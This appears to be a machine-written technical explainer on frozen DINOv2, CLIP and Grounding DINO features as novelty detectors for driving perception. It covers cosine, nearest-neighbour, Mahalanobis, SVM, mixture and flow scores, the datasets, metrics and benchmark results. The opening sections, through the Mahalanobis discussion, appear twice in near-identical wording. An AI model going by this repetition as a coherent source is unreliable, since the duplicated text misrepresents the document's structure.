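# Frozen foundation-model features as novelty detectors for driving perception

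## What is a novelty score on frozen features?

A novelty score is a number that rises as an input becomes less like a set of familiar examples. In automated driving, it can serve as a check on the perception model, the network that segments or detects objects for the car. A high score means that the current camera image is unlike the images that network was trained on, so its output may deserve less trust. One method, which several studies have examined since 2023, uses a second, general-purpose network that is already trained and keeps its weights frozen. The score is the distance between this second network's output for the current image and its outputs for ordinary driving images.

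A segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, has to assign every pixel to one of the benchmark's 19 classes, such as road, car or person. If a crate falls off a lorry and lands in the lane, the model has to give it one of these labels even though none fits. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) points out that such models often make these wrong assignments with high confidence, so their output may carry no sign of trouble. This motivates the use of a monitor, a separate component that decides at run time whether the car should trust the perception model's output.

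### From an image to features

An encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors, called features. The encoders in Meta's DINOv2 family are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches (14 pixels on a side in DINOv2), turn each patch into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers in which every patch can use information from every other. An extra vector, the class token, mixes with the patch vectors in these layers and comes out as a summary of the whole image, as Scardecchia (2025) explains in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*. It doesn't represent a class, despite its name. The encoder therefore produces one feature per patch and one for the whole image, each a list of 384 numbers in the smallest DINOv2 model and 1,536 in the largest. An image 518 pixels square yields 37 × 37 = 1,369 patch features plus the class token.

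Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained these networks without labels. Their method needs two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. From each training image the procedure takes a few large random crops and several small ones, and it distorts each crop separately with colour changes and blur. The teacher receives only the large crops, the student all of them. A small additional network, the head, converts each class token into a long list of scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss compares the two lists for different crops of one image:

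$$L = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\,\log p_{s,j}$$

Here $p_t$ comes from the teacher and $p_s$ from the student. The loss is small when the two networks produce the same output for a crop showing only a wheel and a crop showing the whole car. Gradient descent updates only the student. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow m\,\theta_t + (1-m)\,\theta_s$, with $m$ rising from 0.994 to 1 during training. This is called self-distillation because the targets come from a smoothed copy of the network being trained.

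The second half of the method hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and uses the same kind of loss to train the student to match the teacher's output at the hidden positions. Patch features thus get their own training signal, which matters for locating a novel object, such as a crate, within an image.

Both losses can be minimised by outputting the same vector for every image. To discourage this, the training re-centres the teacher's outputs so that no single answer can dominate, and Oquab and colleagues add a penalty, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log d_{n,i}$, where $d_{n,i}$ is the distance from the feature of image $i$ to its closest neighbour in the batch. Pretraining therefore already uses nearest-neighbour distance, but only to push near-identical features apart. None of these terms makes distance a measure of how odd a street scene is, so the claim that it can serve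 as one is empirical.

"Frozen" means that the encoder's weights don't change after pretraining. Whoever builds the monitor runs a set of familiar driving images through the encoder once and stores the features. This reference set, not the pretraining data, defines what counts as normal. A dog lying in the lane can therefore be far from every stored feature, even though Oquab and colleagues' pretraining images include a million that resemble a dataset of pets. Changing the reference set also redefines what is normal without changing the weights. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, normally use the Cityscapes training images as their reference set. When they test on a second collection with bad-weather images, they add that collection's clear-weather images to the reference set so that a different camera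 and different streets don't count as novel by themselves.

### Three ways to measure distance

Write $f$ for the feature of a new image and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ for the reference features. The simplest comparison is cosine similarity, which looks at direction and ignores length:

$$\cos(f,f_i)=\frac{f\cdot f_i}{\|f\|\,\|f_i\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite), and $1-\cos$ serves as a distance. Keser and colleagues use it in two forms. One averages the similarity over all reference images; the other compares $f$ once with the mean reference feature, which takes far less compute. Because a dot product is linear, the average over $n$ images equals one dot product between the unit-length version of $f$ and the mean of the unit-length reference vectors. Both forms therefore compare $f$ with a prototype, a single vector that represents all the reference images. They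 differ only in whether longer reference vectors weigh more in the mean.

Nearest-neighbour distance keeps the reference images apart. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature to unit length, $z=f/\|f\|$, sort the reference features by their distance to $z$, and take the distance to the $k$-th:

$$r_k(z)=\|z-z_{(k)}\|_2$$

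Others average the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours. For unit-length vectors, $\|z-z_i\|^2 = 2(1-\cos(z,z_i))$, so Euclidean distance and cosine distance rank neighbours in the same order.

The Mahalanobis distance goes back to a summary, but a richer one than a mean. It needs the mean $\mu$ of the reference features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely they spread in each direction and how their coordinates vary together:

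$$d_M(f)=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Suppose the features of familiar images have two uncorrelated coordinates, with mean (0,0), variance 4 along the first axis and variance 0.25 along the second. The point (3,0) is at Euclidean distance 3 from the mean and the point (0,1.5) is at distance 1.5, so by that measure the first is twice as novel. Dividing by the standard deviations, 2 and 0.5, gives Mahalanobis distances of 3/2 = 1.5 and 1.5/0.5 = 3, so the second point is now twice as novel. Familiar images vary widely along the first axis, so a value of 3 there is unremarkable, but they vary little along the second, so a value of 1.5 there is unusual.

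The nearest-neighbour score does better in a different example. Suppose the reference set consists of two tight clusters, with narrow old-town streets at (−4,0) and wide arterial roads at (4,0). A query at (0,0) lies exactly at the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0 and it looks ordinary, even though its nearest neighbour is 4 away. Any score that measures distance from a single centre can miss novel images in the same way.

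This can be fixed when the data come with classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute one mean per class and a covariance shared by all classes, then score a query by its distance to the closest class. If each cluster in the example is a class with variance 0.25 in both directions, the query at (0,0) is now 4/0.5 = 8 from either mean. But a street scene as a whole doesn't belong to a single class, so a frame monitor either uses one mean or fits a mixture of several Gaussians, as Keser and colleagues do.

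Sun and colleagues object that Mahalanobis scoring assumes bell-shaped clusters, and the features they examined failed a statistical test for that shape. They compared it with nearest-neighbour scoring on one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29.15% of novel images on average and the Mahalanobis score 37.94%. Mahalanobis did better on three of the five novel collections but much worse on the other two (83.50% against 47.84% on Places365, a set of scene photographs). I would not infer from this which distance is generally better for driving. A driving reference set may also be too small to estimate the covariance matrix well. For 1,536-number features, the matrix has about 1.18 million distinct entries, and the Cityscapes training set has 2,975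 images.

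## What is a novelty score on frozen features?

A novelty score is a number that increases as an input becomes less like a set of familiar examples. In automated driving, it can serve as a check on the perception model, the network that segments or detects objects for the car. A high score means that the current camera image is unlike the images the perception model was trained on, so the model's output may deserve less trust. One way to compute the score, studied in several papers since 2023, uses a second, general-purpose network that is already trained and whose weights are kept frozen. The score is the distance between this second network's output for the current image and its outputs for ordinary driving images.

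A segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, must assign every pixel one of the benchmark's 19 classes, such as road, car or person. It must do this even for an object that fits none of them, such as a crate that has fallen off a lorry into the lane. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* that such models often make these wrong assignments with high confidence, so the output may give no sign of the error. This has led to interest in monitors, separate components that decide at run time whether the car should trust the perception model.

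### From an image to features

An encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors, called features. The encoders in Meta's DINOv2 family are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches (14 pixels on a side in DINOv2), turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each patch can take in information from all the others. An extra vector, the class token, goes through the same layers, mixes with the patch vectors, and comes out as a summary of the whole image; it does not represent a class, despite its name (Scardecchia, 2025, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*). The encoder therefore produces one feature per patch and one for the image, each a list of 384 numbers in the smallest DINOv2 model and 1,536 in the largest. An image 518 pixels square yields 37 × 37 = 1,369 patch features plus the class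 token.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained these networks without labels. Their method needs two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. From each training image the procedure takes two large random crops and several small ones, and it distorts each crop separately with colour changes and blur. The teacher receives only the large crops, the student all of them. A small additional network, the head, converts each class token into a long list of scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss compares the two lists for different crops of one image:

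$$L = -\sum_j p_{t,j}\,\log p_{s,j}$$

Here $p_t$ comes from the teacher and $p_s$ from the student. The loss is small when the two networks' outputs match, even if one sees a crop showing only a wheel and the other sees a crop showing the whole car. Gradient descent updates only the student. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow m\,\theta_t + (1-m)\,\theta_s$, with $m$ rising from 0.994 to 1 during training. This is called self-distillation because the targets come from a smoothed copy of the network being trained.

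The second half of the method hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, then uses the same kind of loss to penalise any mismatch between the two networks' outputs at the hidden positions. This trains the patch features directly, which matters for locating the crate, not just suspecting that one is there.

Both losses have a trivial solution in which every image gets the same vector. To discourage this, the training re-centres the teacher's outputs so that no single output can dominate, and Oquab and colleagues add a penalty, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log d_{n,i}$, where $d_{n,i}$ is the distance from the feature of image $i$ to its closest neighbour in the batch. The penalty pushes near-identical features apart. Pretraining therefore already uses nearest-neighbour distance, but only to spread images out. None of these terms makes distance a measure of how odd a street scene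 is, so the claim that it can serve as one is empirical.

"Frozen" means that the encoder's weights don't change after pretraining. Whoever builds the monitor runs a set of familiar driving images through the encoder once and stores the features. This reference set, not the pretraining data, defines what counts as normal. A dog lying in the lane can therefore be far from every stored feature, even though DINOv2's pretraining images include a million that resemble a dataset of pets. The definition of normal can also be changed by changing the reference set, without changing the weights. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, normally use the Cityscapes training images as their reference set. When they test on a second collection with bad-weather images, they add that collection's clear-weather images to the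 reference set, so that a different camera and different streets need not count as novel.

### Three ways to measure distance

Write $f$ for the feature of a new image and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ for the reference features. The simplest comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on direction and ignores length:

$$\cos(f,f_i)=\frac{f\cdot f_i}{\|f\|\,\|f_i\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite), and $1-\cos$ serves as a distance. Keser and colleagues use the similarity in two forms. One averages it over all reference images; the other compares $f$ once with the mean reference feature, which takes far less computation. Because a dot product is linear, the average over $n$ images equals one dot product between the unit-length version of $f$ and the mean of the unit-length reference vectors. The first form therefore also reduces the reference images to one prototype,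 a single stored vector that represents them all. The two forms differ only in whether longer reference vectors weigh more in the mean.

Nearest-neighbour distance keeps the reference images apart. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature to unit length, $z=f/\|f\|$, sort the reference features by their distance to $z$, and take the distance to the $k$-th:

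$$r_k(z)=\|z-z_{(k)}\|_2$$

Other novelty scores average the distances to the $k$ closest feature vectors. For unit-length vectors, $\|z-z_i\|^2 = 2(1-\cos(z,z_i))$, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same neighbours.

The Mahalanobis distance goes back to a summary, but a richer one than a mean. It needs the mean $\mu$ of the reference features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely they spread in each direction and how their coordinates vary together:

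$$d_M(f)=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Suppose the features of familiar images have two uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean 0, and variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (3,0) is at Euclidean distance 3 from the mean and the point (0,1.5) is at distance 1.5, so the first seems twice as strange. Dividing by the standard deviations, 2 and 0.5, gives Mahalanobis distances of 3/2 = 1.5 and 1.5/0.5 = 3, which reverses the order. Familiar images vary much more along the first axis, so a value of 3 there is less unusual than a value of 1.5 along the second.

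Nearest-neighbour distance can work better than Mahalanobis distance when the reference set forms separate clusters. Suppose it has two tight clusters, with narrow old-town streets at (−4,0) and wide arterial roads at (4,0). A query at (0,0) is at the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0 and it looks ordinary, even though its nearest neighbour is 4 away.

This problem can be fixed when the data have class labels. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) computes one mean per class and a covariance shared by all classes, then scores a query by its distance to the closest class. If each cluster in the example is a class with variance 0.25 in both directions, the query at (0,0) is now 4/0.5 = 8 from either mean. But a whole street scene doesn't belong to a single class, so a frame monitor has to either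 use one mean or fit a mixture of several Gaussians, as Keser's group does.

Sun and colleagues object that Mahalanobis scoring assumes bell-shaped clusters, and the features they examined failed a statistical test for that shape. They compared it with nearest-neighbour scoring on one image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29.15% of novel images on average and the Mahalanobis score 37.94%. Mahalanobis did better on three of the five novel collections but much worse on the other two (83.50% against 47.84% on Places365, a set of scene photographs), so these results do not support a general ranking for driving. The length of the feature vectors may also contribute to the Mahalanobis score's errors. A later variant, Mahalanobis++, which *A Systematic Analysis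 of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes, scales features to unit length before fitting the means and the covariance. The covariance is also hard to estimate from a driving reference set, because the matrix for features of 1,536 numbers has about 1.18 million distinct entries and the Cityscapes training set has only 2,975 images.

A detector needs a threshold to decide which distances count as novel. Sun's group sets it from familiar data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the procedure as sorting the $k$-th-neighbour distances of the $n$ reference images and taking the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerable share of false alarms. For 2,975 images and $\alpha=0.05$, that is roughly the 2,826th. Keser's group instead describes choosing the threshold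 with a few familiar and a few novel samples, which requires already having examples of novel data.

### Whose features?

Researchers first applied these distances to the features of the model they wanted to check. Lee and colleagues scored the hidden-layer activations of a trained classifier, arguing that its final probabilities can be high even for inputs far from anything in training. Their method does not require retraining the classifier. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detectors, applies the same two distances to the detector's own features, with one feature per detected object. An object that the detector misses has no feature and so gets no score.

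*Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) later applied a novelty score to street scenes. It stored 100,000 reference features from a segmentation model's encoder and scored each location in a new image by the average distance from its feature to the three nearest stored ones. The test set was RoadAnomaly, a collection of web images with animals and odd vehicles on roads. For one transformer model, average precision (a measure of how cleanly a score picks out anomalous pixels) rose from 56.39 with a score computed from the model's outputs to 79.47 with the distance score. When the same distance formula was applied to features from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, average precision fell from 28.58 with the output-based score to 27.81.

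Since a novelty score depends so much on the representation, it is natural to use features from a better pretrained model. *AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) does this for factory inspection, using frozen DINOv2 patch features from as little as one flawless part as its reference set. Keser's group did the same for whole driving frames.

Using the perception model's own features requires no second network, and because the model's output depends on them, a disturbance in those features is directly relevant to what the car will do. A separate encoder works without access to the perception model's internals, which a supplier may keep closed. Its broad pretraining can also preserve differences that a network doesn't need to represent when it is trained on only 19 classes.

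### Frames, pixels and two kinds of shift

A monitor can give one score for the whole frame or one for every pixel. Frame scoring takes a single feature per image, commonly the class token, and compares it with the reference images' features. The score measures how much the scene differs from the reference data, but not where it differs. Pixel scoring compares each patch feature with stored patch features. Damm and colleagues use the cosine distance to the closest stored patch, then interpolate the coarse grid of distances to image size and smooth it.

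One can also combine patch scores into a frame score, but the method of combining them matters. Damm's group averages the highest 1% of patch distances. A street image of about 2,044 × 1,022 pixels has 146 × 73 = 10,658 patches, so the top 1% is about 107 of them. A distant crate 56 pixels on a side covers about 16 patches. Even if all 16 stand out, the other 91 or so values in the average come from ordinary road and buildings. This average may therefore dilute the signal from a small obstacle in a street, even though it suits detecting a scratch on a screw.

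The crate is an example of semantic shift, in which an object appears that belongs to none of the training classes. Covariate shift is a change in how familiar things look, such as cars and kerbs in fog, in rain or at night. Frame monitors are usually meant to detect both. Pixel benchmarks mostly cover semantic shift, since dense fog leaves no single region to mark as the anomaly. Neither kind of shift is the same as an error, because the perception model may handle an unfamiliar scene well and fail on a familiar one.

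### The datasets

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) introduced 5,000 finely annotated images with 30 classes, of which the benchmark keeps 19. *Semantic Segmentation for Urban-Scene Images* (2021) gives the usual split as 2,975 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The images come from fifty cities and, according to *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020), were taken in daytime and good weather, so fog or darkness counts as a covariate shift for a model trained on them.

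Pinggera and colleagues' *Lost and Found* (2016) contains 112 stereo video sequences from 13 street scenarios, with 37 types of obstacle on the road, including crates. Shoeb and colleagues note that it matches Cityscapes in lighting, camera settings and region, so it comes close to isolating semantic shift. But *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists parking lots and industrial areas among the typical settings in *Lost and Found*, and a frame score could respond to those as well as to the obstacles.

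SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. The anomaly track extends RoadAnomaly, and the obstacle track has 327 test images with 388 obstacles, some of them at night or in snow. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that the obstacle images were recorded in Germany and Switzerland. Fishyscapes is a pixel-level benchmark with two parts. One overlays synthetic anomalies on images, and the other has 100 validation and 275 test images from Lost and Found. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) explains that the Lost and Found images were selected to avoid things, such as people, that Cityscapes already covers.

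The remaining three datasets appear mainly in frame studies. ACDC contains real images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, along with clear-weather images. Foggy Cityscapes adds synthetic fog of graded density to Cityscapes images, so only appearance changes. The Indian Driving Dataset shows Indian streets, with objects and weather that Cityscapes lacks, so it mixes both kinds of shift.

### Reading the numbers

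AUROC, one of three measures that recur, is the probability that a random novel item gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It does not depend on how rare the novel items are.

Average precision (AP) depends on how common anomalies are. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are anomalous, recall is the share of anomalous items that the monitor flags, and AP averages precision over all levels of recall. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of anomalous pixels and 1% of normal ones. If 1% of all pixels are anomalous, its precision is about 49%. If only 0.1% are, the same monitor's precision falls to about 9%. Shoeb's group prefers AP to AUROC for pixels because anomalous pixels are so rare, but AP's dependence on rarity also makes its values hard to compare across datasets. Pixel measures also give more weight to objects that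 take up more of the image, so a nearby crate counts many times more than a distant one.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but the two literatures define positives differently. Keser's group and Sun's treat familiar images as positives, so their FPR95 is a miss rate, the share of novel frames that the monitor accepts as familiar at the threshold where it accepts 95% of familiar frames. Pixel studies treat anomalous pixels as positives, so their FPR95 is a false alarm rate, the share of normal pixels that the monitor flags at the threshold where it flags 95% of anomalous ones. The difference is easy to overlook because lower is better in both.

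The frame and pixel versions of FPR95 can differ widely for the same monitor on the same data. If 80 of 100 novel items score above every familiar item and the other 20 have scores spread just like the familiar ones, AUROC is 0.90. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar items also accepts 19 of those 20 novel items, so the frame version is 19%. To flag 95 novel items, the threshold has to drop until it catches 15 of the 20, which also flags 75% of familiar items, so the pixel version is 75%. In a more extreme real case, the method listed as LR in the tables of Shoeb's group reaches an AP of 83.70 on a filtered version of Lost and Found but has an FPR95 of 100%. It finds most anomalous pixels with few false alarms, but flagging 95% of them means flagging every normal pixel too.

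The conventions also differ in the data they require. An engineer can use familiar data alone to set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar frames before the car is deployed. Setting a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels requires labelled anomalies, and the 95% rate holds only for similar anomalies.

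## How well do frozen features flag unfamiliar frames?

In a paper presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2025, Keser and colleagues combined 19 frozen encoders with five novelty scores. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar frames. On Lost and Found, which contains real road obstacles, the best combination still accepted 16% of the novel frames as familiar. The best combination with a DINOv2 encoder accepted 30%.

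Keser and colleagues used the 500 Cityscapes validation images as familiar test frames. For semantic shift, they used Lost and Found, along with Bravo-Synobj, a set of Cityscapes images to which a generative model has added out-of-place objects. In the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and the Indian Driving Dataset, both the objects and the surroundings differ from the familiar frames. In another group of test sets, only the weather and light differ.

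Keser and colleagues give two reasons for scoring whole frames. First, if one part of an image is unlike the training data, other parts probably are too, so the car should reprocess or distrust the entire image. Second, scoring each pixel of a 2,048 × 1,024 image creates about two million chances for a false alarm instead of one.

### The encoders

The 19 encoders come from four families, which differ mainly in what their training used besides images. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. The training pulls each image's feature towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The benchmark includes eight versions of CLIP, five of them convolutional networks (ResNets) and three vision transformers.

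DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, uses the same student-and-teacher scheme but without the hidden patches. It learns from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, without using their labels. The test includes five DINO encoders and four DINOv2 encoders. Keser and colleagues point out that DINOv2's pretraining data includes Cityscapes. They argue correctly that this overlap can't explain their best results, which come from other encoders, but the overlap may still have helped or hurt DINOv2.

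Grounding DINO is an object detector that finds whatever a text prompt names. It extends a detector called DINO, which is separate from Meta's model of the same name. It was trained on images in which annotators had drawn boxes around objects and linked some of them to phrases. Its image encoder is a Swin transformer, which starts with small patches and merges neighbouring ones in deeper layers. The benchmark includes two sizes of this encoder, Swin-T and Swin-B. Keser and colleagues leave out the text part and join the outputs of the image encoder's last three layers, so the feature mixes fine and coarse detail.

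### Five scores for a frame

Two of the five scores use cosine similarity, one comparing a new frame with all reference images and the other with their mean. Neither is a nearest-neighbour score, even though the first uses every reference image. Suppose half of the reference features are (1,0) and half are (0,1). A new frame at (1,0) duplicates half of the reference set, yet its average similarity is only (1+0)/2 = 0.5. A frame at (0.71,0.71) matches no reference image, but its average similarity is 0.71, so it looks more familiar than the duplicate. Nearest-neighbour distance reverses this order, giving 0 for the duplicate and 0.77 for the other frame.

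The benchmark includes a nearest-neighbour score only as a baseline on the features of a segmentation network. We therefore can't tell from its results for frozen foundation-model features how well the $k$-th-neighbour distance of Sun and colleagues would do on those features.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the reference features. It maps each feature $f$ to a new vector $\phi(f)$ and looks for a plane that has the mapped features on one side and the origin on the other, with the plane as far from the origin as possible:

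$$\min_{w,\xi,\rho}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i-\rho\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\phi(f_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

Here $w$ and $\rho$ define the plane, $\xi_i$ is the amount by which reference image $i$ falls short of it, and $\nu$ caps the share of reference images that may fall short. A new frame scores $w\cdot\phi(f)-\rho$, and a low score marks the frame as novel. If $\phi$ is the feature map of a Gaussian kernel, a common choice, the score equals $\sum_i\alpha_i\exp(-\gamma\|f-f_i\|^2)-\rho$. Each reference image with a positive weight $\alpha_i$ then adds more the closer it is to the new frame, so this is the most similar of the five to a neighbour score.

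Keser and colleagues tried several kernels and settings and kept the combination with the highest average value on the reference images. This rule is questionable because kernels produce values on different scales, so it can favour a kernel that yields large numbers over one that fits the data well.

A Gaussian mixture describes the reference features as $K$ bell-shaped clusters, each with its own weight $\pi_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. The score is the log of the density at the new feature:

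$$\log p(f)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(f\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

With a single cluster, this becomes

$$\log p(f)=-\tfrac12\,d_M(f)^2-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$$

where $d$ is the length of the feature. Only the first term depends on the frame, so a one-cluster mixture ranks frames exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does, and its AUROC and FPR95 are identical. With one cluster for the old-town streets and another for the arterial roads, a mixture also avoids the blind spot halfway between them.

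Keser and colleagues choose the number of clusters, $K$, by minimising the Akaike information criterion, which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. For features of 1,024 numbers, each extra cluster adds 525,824 parameters. Adding a cluster therefore lowers the criterion only if the log-likelihood rises by more than that, or by about 177 per image over 2,975 images. Where the criterion is lowest with one cluster, the benchmark's mixture result is a Mahalanobis result.

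The fifth score, a normalizing flow, is a neural network $g$ that warps the cloud of reference features into a standard bell shape. The network has to be invertible, which makes it possible to compute the density at the original feature:

$$\log p(f)=\log\mathcal N(g(f)\mid 0,I)+\log\left|\det J_g(f)\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $f$. If familiar features had one coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, then $g(f)=f/2$ would rescale them to standard deviation 1, and the determinant would contribute a factor of 1/2. If $g$ could only shift features and transform them linearly, the flow would again describe one Gaussian and rank frames by Mahalanobis distance.

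The flow gains its extra flexibility from layers that treat the two halves of a feature, $x_1$ and $x_2$, differently:

$$y_1=x_1,\qquad y_2=x_2\odot\exp(s(x_1))+t(x_1)$$

The functions $s$ and $t$ are small neural networks, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Given $y_1$ and $y_2$, we can recover $x_2$ by subtracting $t$ from $y_2$ and dividing by $\exp(s)$. The log-determinant is the sum of the entries of $s$. Because $s$ depends on $x_1$, the normal spread of some coordinates can depend on the values of others. For example, if a coordinate varies widely on open roads but hardly at all in narrow streets, a flow can learn a different spread for each setting, which a single covariance matrix can't represent.

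### New objects on the road

The table shows the lowest FPR95 for each family, with the encoder and score that achieved it.

| Family | Training used | Lost and Found | Synthetic objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | images, boxes, phrases | 0.16 (Swin-B or Swin-T, flow) | 0.02 (Swin-B, flow) |
| CLIP | images, captions | 0.23 (RN50x64, mixture) | 0.42 (RN50x4, flow) |
| DINOv2 | images only | 0.30 (ViT-G, average similarity) | 0.63 (ViT-L, flow) |
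| DINO | images only | 0.45 (ViT-B/8, mixture) | 0.59 (ViT-B/8, mixture) |

These numbers are optimistic, because each is the best of many combinations on the same frames used for the test. The choice of score matters a great deal and doesn't carry over well from one test set to the other. On Lost and Found, the mixture gives the lowest FPR95 for 11 of the 19 encoders, but for all four DINOv2 models one of the cosine scores or the SVM does best. With DINOv2's largest model, ViT-G, average similarity gives an FPR95 of 0.30 on Lost and Found but 0.73 on the synthetic objects.

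Grounding DINO is an exception, since it comes first on both test sets, but it needs a flow to do so. On the synthetic objects, the same Swin-B features give an FPR95 of 0.83 with average similarity, 0.58 with the mixture and 0.02 with the flow. The features evidently contain the information that separates the two groups of frames, but in a form that a distance from the mean doesn't pick up.

Small gaps in these results mean little. A threshold that accepts 95% of 500 familiar frames could easily accept anywhere from 93% to 97% of such frames in general, even if the 500 were independent of each other. The two cosine scores can rank frames differently only if the reference vectors differ in length. Their AUROCs agree to within 0.01 for every encoder on the synthetic objects, but with the same encoders and reference set they differ by as much as 0.08 on Lost and Found (0.81 against 0.73 for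 DINO's ViT-B/8). That discrepancy is possible but hard to explain from the formulas, which is another reason not to rely on differences of a few hundredths.

Larger encoders don't reliably help either. DINOv2's smallest model scores 0.31 on Lost and Found with the SVM, about the same as the 0.30 for its largest model, whose features are four times as long.

### Does the training or the architecture matter?

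In the benchmark's preprint, Keser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's success to the design of the Swin transformer. Their explanation can be checked against the baselines they also ran, which were encoders of the same designs trained to classify labeled ImageNet photographs. The next table compares encoders with roughly the same architecture by their lowest FPR95 on Lost and Found across all the scores tried.

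| Architecture | Images only | ImageNet labels | Captions or boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.80 (DINO) | 0.62 | 0.36 (CLIP) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.52 (DINO) | 0.53 | 0.33 (CLIP) |
| ViT-L | 0.37 (DINOv2) | 0.39 | 0.41 (CLIP) |
| Swin-B | not tested | 0.44 | 0.16 (Grounding DINO) |

The Swin-B row contradicts the explanation by architecture. The same design scores 0.44 after training on ImageNet labels and 0.16 after training on boxes and phrases. With a flow, the gap is wider on the synthetic objects, at 0.53 against 0.02. The published version of the paper moves towards an explanation by training, crediting diverse, multimodal pretraining. The choice of layers may also contribute, since Keser and colleagues describe joining the last three only for Grounding DINO.

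The two model families at the top of the benchmark were both trained on text, and Grounding DINO was also trained on bounding boxes, so the results clearly don't favor self-supervision. But with the large vision transformer, the three kinds of training perform about equally, and DINOv2 is slightly ahead of CLIP, so the advantage of text isn't clear. CLIP was also trained on several hundred times as many images as DINO, so comparing the first two rows can't separate the effect of captions from that of scale.

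The preprint's claim that foundation models consistently beat ImageNet-trained ones is too strong. The ImageNet-trained ViT-L/16 has a lower FPR95 than every DINO encoder and DINOv2's ViT-B, whose best is 0.44.

Autoencoders did much worse. An autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from that vector. Keser and colleagues trained theirs on the Cityscapes reference images, with vectors of 128 to 1,024 numbers. The best FPR95 on Lost and Found was 0.65, and one version had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance. Learning from the familiar domain alone evidently didn't produce useful features here, probably because the training minimised the average error over all pixels, and a crate covers so few pixels that reconstructing it badly barely raises the average.

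The preprint's table of these baselines has its SVM and mixture headings swapped. It lists an FPR95 of 0.62 for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 under the SVM, but the published paper by Keser and colleagues gives the same value as a mixture result. The preprint's other tables agree with the published version on CLIP and Grounding DINO. The swap doesn't affect the comparison above, which uses the best score in each case.

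### How large is an obstacle in the encoder's input?

A Cityscapes image is 2,048 pixels wide, but many encoders expect an input only 224 pixels wide. Resizing the full image to that width shrinks an obstacle 40 pixels across to 40 × 224/2,048 ≈ 4.4 pixels. In a DINOv2 model with patches of 14 × 14 pixels, the obstacle then fills about a tenth of one of the input's 256 patches. The feature for the whole frame has to reflect the obstacle along with everything else in the scene. CLIP's standard preprocessing instead scales the image's height to 224 pixels and keeps the central square. This leaves the obstacle nearly 9 pixels across but cuts off the left and right quarters of the image.

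The paper doesn't give the input size for the foundation models. The autoencoder's layer sizes imply that its input was 224 × 224, because halving 224 four times gives 14, and the preprint lists 50,176 values, which is 14 × 14 × 256. Grounding DINO's standard preprocessing allows a width of up to 1,333 pixels, at which the same obstacle would be 26 pixels across. If Keser and colleagues kept each model's defaults, Grounding DINO had about six times as much detail in each direction as an encoder with a 224-pixel input, which could explain part of its lead.

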